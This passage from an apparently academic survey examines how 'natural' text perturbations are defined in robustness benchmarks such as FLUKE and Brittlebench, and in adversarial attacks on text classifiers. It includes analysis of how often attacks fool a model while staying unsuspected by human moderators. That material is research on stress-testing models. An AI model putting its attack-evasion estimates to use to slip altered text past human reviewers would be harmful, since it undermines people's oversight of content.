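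Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, address the related problem that readers often can't tell which evaluations are comparable. Howcroft's team used the paper's classification to organise the 71 qualities. One of its distinctions is whether raters judge a text by itself, against the input it came from, or against something outside both, such as the way people normally write.

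This distinction fits three of the four meanings of "natural" well but does not cover the fourth, found text. Judging fluency requires only the text, noticing a change requires comparing the text with the original, and judging human-likeness requires knowledge of how people write.

Even carefully separated questions can be too similar to measure different things. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), raters scored stories for fluency by answering "How fluent is the English text?" and for naturalness by answering "Does the text seem to be natural English text?" The second question doesn't mention a human author, a possible alteration or anything else that fluency leaves out. Readers can at least see this problem when a paper prints the exact wording of its questions, as Howcroft's team recommends. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) turned some of the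 team's categories into a standard form for reporting such experiments.

### A study that crosses fluency with origin

No study described here both varies fluency and origin independently and gives each question to different raters. A researcher could do both with a few hundred short restaurant reviews, each shown in its original form and in four altered versions.

| Who makes the change | Fluent version | Less fluent version |
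|---|---|---|
| A person | Rewords the review carefully | Retypes it in a hurry and leaves the slips in |
| A program | Rewords it with a language model | Inserts errors or poorly fitting words |

The experiment's records would establish who made each change. Separate groups of raters would then answer one question each:

1. The first group rates how well formed and readable the text is.
2. The second says whether a computer has altered it.
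3. The third labels the sentiment, to test validity.
4. The fourth sees the altered text next to the original and marks any differences.

Only raters in the fourth group would see two versions of the same review, because their task is to compare them. The first three groups would also rate unaltered originals as a baseline. The researcher would measure whether the changes are human-like by checking how often similar ones occur in other people's writing.

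The fluency ratings would allow a fair comparison between people and programs. The researcher would select texts so that the human-made and program-made changes in each column had the same average fluency. Suppose readers then suspected the following shares of texts (the numbers are invented):

| Who made the change | Fluent (%) | Less fluent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 20 | 35 |
| A program | 25 | 60 |

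Lower fluency raises suspicion by 15 points when a person made the change and by 35 points when a program did, so suspicion doesn't depend on fluency alone. Given these results, a fluency score would predict suspicion fairly well for one kind of change and badly for the other.

The study would need to be larger than Qian's to detect small differences. If the true flag rates were 7.3% and 14.7%, a researcher would need about 280 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

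The less fluent versions would be the hardest part. If people produce typos and the program produces badly chosen words, the rows differ in type of error as well as in origin. To avoid this, the researcher could have the program imitate typing slips or, as Mozes and colleagues did, have people replace single words.

Raters see only the text, not its origin, so if a person and a program produce exactly the same words, the ratings can differ only by chance. A gap between the rows would therefore mean that people's changes have some visible feature that the fluency ratings don't capture, such as which words they affect or how the errors cluster. The researcher could then look for that feature and test whether it distinguishes human changes from synthetic ones in new texts.

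## How the chosen meaning changes the robustness result

Two recent benchmarks tested GPT-5 and disagreed on whether typos or rewriting affect it more. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong et al., 2025) altered existing test items and measured how often the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Averaged over six tasks, this happened for 3.8% of items after a spelling error and 7.2% after a rewrite in casual English. In *Brittlebench*, typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points and free rewording lowered it by 4.6.

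A reader of the first benchmark would conclude that GPT-5 handles misspellings better than rewordings, and a reader of the second would conclude the reverse. Both could call the changes they worry about natural, the first because reworded text is fluent and the second because people make typos.

### A collection that admitted every meaning

Older tools often did not use a single meaning of "natural". *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is a library of 117 small programs, submitted by researchers, that alter text to measure average-case performance. They cover accidental and deliberate human mistakes, differences between social groups, changes of style and syntax, and artificial text that people can still understand.

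The library also contains 23 filters, which select existing texts with a certain property, such as length or toxicity, without changing them. A filter applied to customer reviews would therefore produce a test set of found text. Dhole and colleagues argue that an ordinary random sample mostly tests common phenomena and neglects rare ones.

Tags mark some of the differences. For example, a program that replaces amounts of money is tagged as possibly changing the text's meaning. But a user who runs the whole library and averages the results gets a score that doesn't correspond to any single definition of "natural".

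### Where fluent changes did more damage

Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make small changes to items from six tasks:

- working out whom a pronoun refers to;
- detecting contradictions in a dialogue;
- finding the names of people, places and other entities;
- labelling the sentiment of film reviews;
- solving school arithmetic problems;
- following precise writing instructions.

They made about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each task. For the first four tasks, online workers checked that the change was correct and the text still fluent. Other workers then labelled the altered text without seeing the original label. For the last two tasks, the researchers checked whether each item still had an answer and whether that answer had changed.

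They tested three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) on the first four tasks, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on all six. Their score, which they call unrobustness, is:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

N is the number of items, oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original item i correctly and 0 if not, and mᵢ is the same for the altered version. A U of 10 means that 10% of items changed between right and wrong, in either direction. (Finding names allows partial credit, so the values there can be fractions.)

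| Change | Example | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "fantastic" → "fantstic" | 4.0 |
| Punctuation and spacing | "little movie" → "littlemovie" | 4.2 |
| Capital letters | "professor" → "pRoFeSsOr" | 6.0 |
| Word replacement | "suspect" → "doubt" | 6.0 |
| Casual style | "a child" → "a kid", with the rest reworded | 8.7 |
| Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" | 9.6 |
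| Active to passive | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 10.0 |
| Negation | "were afraid" → "were not afraid" | 19.5 |

These are plain averages of the six task results. The gap is wider in the paper's own overall figures, 2.9 for spelling and 13.3 for Singlish, but its spelling figure leaves out three of the tasks.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that models are less robust to "natural, fluent" modifications than to corrupted text. They use "natural" to mean fluent. If it meant human-like instead, a missing letter would be at least as natural as a passive sentence, and the same results would show that models cope fairly well with one common kind of natural change.

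The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Switching to the passive gave a U of 26.2 for pronouns but 2.6 for arithmetic. When models had to find names, changing capitalization (11.5) mattered more than casual style (8.8) or Singlish (8.5), because capitals help identify names in English.

### Where typos did more damage

*Brittlebench* applies its changes mainly to six sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. A program added the typos and extra spaces, and GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase: one with new vocabulary, one with new sentence structure and one with no restrictions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, and a minus sign means a gain.

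| Model | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Unrestricted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | −3.2 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on each of the three kinds. But GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the program only put spaces around punctuation marks, so its losses aren't specific to rewording. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less stable.

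The type of change can determine which model looks better. Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.5 by about 2.6 points on the paraphrased questions, but Claude leads by 0.4 points on the questions with typos. That lead is tiny, but among the six openly released models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

Reasoning step by step before answering only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

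*Brittlebench* also combines all its changes into one brittleness score. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variation in Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = variation between questions + average variation between versions of the same question

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Correctness varies between versions of a question only for those last 20 questions, where the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the second part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

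For most of the openly released models, the score was about half. This score is an upper limit on the effect of the changes, because the researchers ran each version once and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

The brittleness score also depends on which changes the mix includes. One change puts five quotation marks before and after the prompt. Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points with this change, compared with 8.5 for typos and at most 0.6 for any paraphrase. A researcher who wanted only changes that ordinary users make would probably leave out the quotation marks and get a lower brittleness score for the same model.

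### Why the two benchmarks disagree

**The amount of change differs.** A typical spelling change in FLUKE affects one or two letters in the whole text. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question would have about ten misspelled words. In *Brittlebench*'s tests of Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy mostly fell as the number of typos rose.

The amount of change also helps explain the ranking within FLUKE. Casual style and Singlish can affect a whole sentence, while the spelling test affects one word. Two other tests replace one word with another fluent one, either a derived word ("killed" becomes "assassinated") or a compound ("new" becomes "brand-new"). When only one word changed, it hardly mattered whether the new version was fluent. Over the four tasks that include these two tests, the average U was 3.7 for derived words and 4.5 for compounds,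 compared with 4.3 for misspellings.

**The scores count different things.** FLUKE counts every answer that changes between right and wrong, but the losses in *Brittlebench* are net changes in accuracy, so repaired answers cancel out broken ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss of accuracy (points) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
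| Typos | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Typos look much worse than paraphrases when measured by loss of accuracy, but slightly better when measured by U, even though both scores come from the same answers. Broken and repaired answers cancelling each other out, as happened in Tran's test of easily confused words, may explain some of this disagreement. Finding out how much would require separate counts of broken and repaired answers for both benchmarks.

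Some changes to a text alter the correct answer, which matters most for negation. Workers gave a different label to 53% of the negated film reviews, 49% of the negated pronoun items and 41% of the negated dialogues. When the label changes, a model has to change its answer to stay correct, which is a different skill from ignoring a typo. But Otmakhova and colleagues list no changed labels for casual style or Singlish, and both still had at least twice the effect of misspellings.

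Changes to the correct answer are also unlikely to explain the damage from typos in *Brittlebench*. *Brittlebench* used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted function words, or merged and split words. The check flagged only five questions where the alteration had damaged information needed for the answer. Three people checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time.

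**Models may handle the paraphrases well because a model wrote them.** *Brittlebench* suggests that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language, or that models handle machine-written text better. Alternatively, models may really be robust to rewording. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which human-written paraphrases of instructions consistently lowered performance. That supports the explanation that models handle machine-written text better, although rewording may affect instructions and exam questions differently.

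Machine authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also wrote the changes in FLUKE. But FLUKE's prompts asked for particular forms, including slang and a dialect, that probably moved the text away from standard English. Otmakhova and colleagues also compared how well GPT-4o produced each kind of change with how well it handled that change, and found no clear relationship. A better test would have people and GPT-4o paraphrase the same exam questions, with the same amount of rewording, and compare models' scores on the two versions.

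The tasks require different information. A model can often answer a science question from its key terms, regardless of word order. To resolve a pronoun, it has to work out who did what to whom, which a new sentence structure can make harder. Changing sentences to the passive affected pronoun resolution about ten times as much as arithmetic, so even identical paraphrases could seem harmless or damaging depending on the benchmark.

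Model size also affects the result. On arithmetic, misspellings gave a U of 10 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 2 with either 70 or 405 billion. Negation stayed much harder, with a U of 22, 17 and 18 for the same three models. A test made up of small typos may therefore show large gains from bigger models that a test of negation would not.

### How many attacks succeed, stay valid and avoid suspicion?

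Researchers can measure several properties correctly and still get a misleading result by averaging each one separately. Suppose an attack makes a model fail on 80% of inputs, and the texts that fool the model match the average rates from the survey of 378 readers described earlier. Readers in that survey gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and did not suspect a computer in 39.67%.

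A security researcher wants to know how often the attack produces a text that fools the model, keeps its correct answer and raises no suspicion. If the three properties are independent, the answer is:

0.80 × 0.7186 × 0.3967 = 0.228, or 22.8% of inputs

But whether a text is valid and whether it goes unsuspected may not be independent. Out of 1,000 inputs, the attack succeeds on 800, producing about 575 valid texts and about 317 unsuspected ones. If all the unsuspected texts are also valid, 317 texts, or 31.7% of inputs, pass every test. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, only 575 + 317 − 800 = 92 texts pass, or 9.2%.

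The same separate averages are therefore consistent with an attack that works on fewer than one input in ten or on almost one in three. If the validity and suspicion rates came from all altered texts, including those that failed to fool the model, the possible range would be wider, from 0% to 39.7%.

The researcher has to count the individual texts that pass all three tests, because even more precise averages would not show how many do. In the survey, each reader answered both questions about the same text, so the individual answers contain information about the overlap that the published averages leave out.

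The joint figure also needs a baseline. Readers gave the expected label to 88.78% of the untouched reviews and did not suspect 78.57% of them. If the two results were independent, only about 70% of untouched reviews would pass both tests.

The result also depends on whether the researcher checks the texts after the attack or during the search. An attack that stops at the first successful change may miss a later one that would also have been valid and not raised suspicion, so checking afterwards can underestimate what a careful attacker could do. Adding rules to the search usually lowers the success rate too, as it did when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints.

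### Does training on unrealistic changes help?

If training on easily made, unnatural changes protected models against natural ones, the chosen meaning of "natural" would matter less for making models robust, though it would still matter for testing them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training gives this protection for text, network traffic and malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

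For text, they used DistilBERT, a small classifier. They trained it once on clean data and then four times on altered data. The alterations came either from DeepWordBug, which changes characters ("poorly" becomes "pKorly"), or from TextFooler. They then attacked the models with PWWS, which, like TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The table shows the percentage of attacked texts that each model still labelled correctly.

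| Task | Clean training only | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings helped somewhat, but less than training on word replacements. This remained true when the number of training rounds rose to 20, with about four times as many misspelled texts.

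Dyrmishi and colleagues call TextFooler and PWWS realistic because these attacks replace words with synonyms, which is meant to satisfy the four constraints of Morris and colleagues. They supported this with a proofreading program, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The program mainly checks spelling and grammar, so "realistic" here means fluent. Human readers later suspected that many texts with replaced words had been altered, and some of DeepWordBug's misspellings may look more like ordinary human errors than a replacement such as "gargantuan food" does.

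The comparison also mixes the effect of realism with that of similarity between the training and test attacks. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words, so training on one exposes a model to the kind of change the other makes. To test whether realism itself matters, researchers could train one model on badly chosen word replacements and another on human-like typos, then attack both with well-chosen synonyms.

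The results for network traffic suggest that an attack's similarity to a realistic attack matters more than its own realism. The classifier detects traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Its inputs must obey rules, for example that total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. An attack borrowed from image research broke the rules every time, but training on it raised accuracy against a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset, as did training on the realistic attack itself. The two attacks changed the inputs in nearly the same direction. On malware, where the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much smaller, training on unrealistic attacks helped little or not at all.

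A lack of similarity may also explain why training on keyboard typos did not help Belinkov and Bisk's model with real misspellings. Wu and colleagues did find a benefit for Wikipedia edits, though their selection of test items may have exaggerated it. These experiments give no general reason to expect that training on unrealistic changes will help with natural ones. A researcher who trains a model this way should test it on the natural changes that matter for its use.

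### Choosing a meaning for the purpose

The table matches four common purposes of testing with the meaning of "natural" each one requires. The last column shows which of the five restaurant reviews would belong in each test. The reviews feature, in order, (1) "gargantuan" food, (2) a Cyrillic letter, (3) two typos, (4) a fluent rewording and (5) dialect.

| Purpose | Meaning of "natural" | Main score | Suitable reviews |
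|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability for ordinary users | Found or human-like | Average case | 3, 4, 5 |
| Security where a person reads the text | Unnoticed, usually in the sense of unsuspected | Worst case | 2, 4, and 3 if the reader tolerates typos |
| Security where nobody reads the text | None required | Worst case | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Linguistic competence | Fluent in the variety tested | Accuracy for each kind of change | 4, and 5 for dialect |

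To test how well a system works for ordinary users, it is best to start with a sample of the messages they send, because it contains their real mix of topics, dialects and errors. Human-like changes can help identify which feature causes a failure, provided that they are about as frequent as in the users' own writing. If a bank's customers misspell one word in 20, testing its system on prompts with typos in half the words reveals little about the system's daily error rate, though it may show how the system handles messages from the most careless customers.

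When **a person reads the text**, such as an editor or moderator, an attacker has to fool the model without making that person intervene. The joint count from the previous example is the right kind of score for this, as long as the survey resembles the reader's real situation. Not every attack has to preserve the expected label. A spammer, for instance, only needs the advertisement to survive.

When nobody reads the text, requiring altered inputs to be natural can make a system look safer than it is. The five quotation marks that hurt Qwen3-8B would be unrepresentative of what customers type, but an attacker who can submit any string may use them. Researchers should still check that the altered input achieves the attacker's goal.

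For tests of **linguistic competence**, the text should be fluent and the correct answer certain, but the sentence can be one that people rarely write. One arithmetic problem in FLUKE asks how many children in a class of 12 boys and 12 girls are not on the school team. In the original, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the team, so the answer is 17. GPT-4o added "not" to the second sentence, so those fractions now describe the children who are not on the team, and the answer is 4 + 3 = 7. A model that still answers 17 has missed the negation, but a test that assumed an unchanged answer would mark it correct.

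Some altered problems have no answer. In one problem that asks for the number of blue birds, GPT-4o replaced "blue birds" with "sprat birds" in one sentence. Nobody can know whether sprat birds are blue, so the researchers rejected the problem. A competence test that kept such problems would count a sensible refusal to answer as an error.

### What a study should report

Tran warns that two studies can report results for "typos" and mean different edits. The IBM catalogue has three entries with similar names. One introduces character errors into words, another imitates keyboard slips, phonetic spellings and other common human mistakes, and the third uses a language model to rewrite the text with natural typos.

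Tran proposes shared definitions, so that a named perturbation with the same settings and random seed always gives the same result. In the catalogue's own tests, the perturbations that don't use a language model gave the same result every time. Shared definitions would make studies easier to compare, but only if researchers also publish their settings, since a typo program can alter 1% of words or 50%. Reproducibility also doesn't make a change natural, because a program can put the same implausible typo in the same place every time.

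A study that claims to test natural changes should therefore report:

- **Meaning:** whether "natural" means fluent, unnoticed, human-like or found.
- **Unit judged:** whether the claim concerns a word, a sentence, a whole text or a dataset, and whether readers saw one version or both.
- **Instrument:** the exact question put to readers, or the automatic score and the model that produced it.
- **Baseline:** the same measurement for unaltered text.
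- **Validity:** how people established the correct answer for the altered text, and how many items the researchers rejected.
- **Selection:** how many changes each text received, and whether the researchers applied them at random, searched for harmful ones or kept only those that made a model fail.

The table fills in this list for one change from each benchmark.

| | FLUKE: casual style | *Brittlebench*: typos |
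|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fluent | Human-like in aim, since the benchmark is meant to reflect users' mistakes |
| Unit judged | A short text, shown with its original | No judgment of naturalness |
| Instrument | Workers' yes-or-no judgment of whether the change was correct and fluent | None for naturalness |
| Baseline | No fluency rate given for unaltered text | None for naturalness |
| Validity | Workers or researchers checked the new answer | A language model and three people checked samples |
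| Selection | Random items, with faulty changes removed | Each word has a 50% chance of a typo |

The workers accepted 93% of the casual rewrites, which is good evidence that those texts were fluent but doesn't show how often people write that way. The validity checks on the typos were careful, but there is no comparable evidence that people make such errors at that rate.
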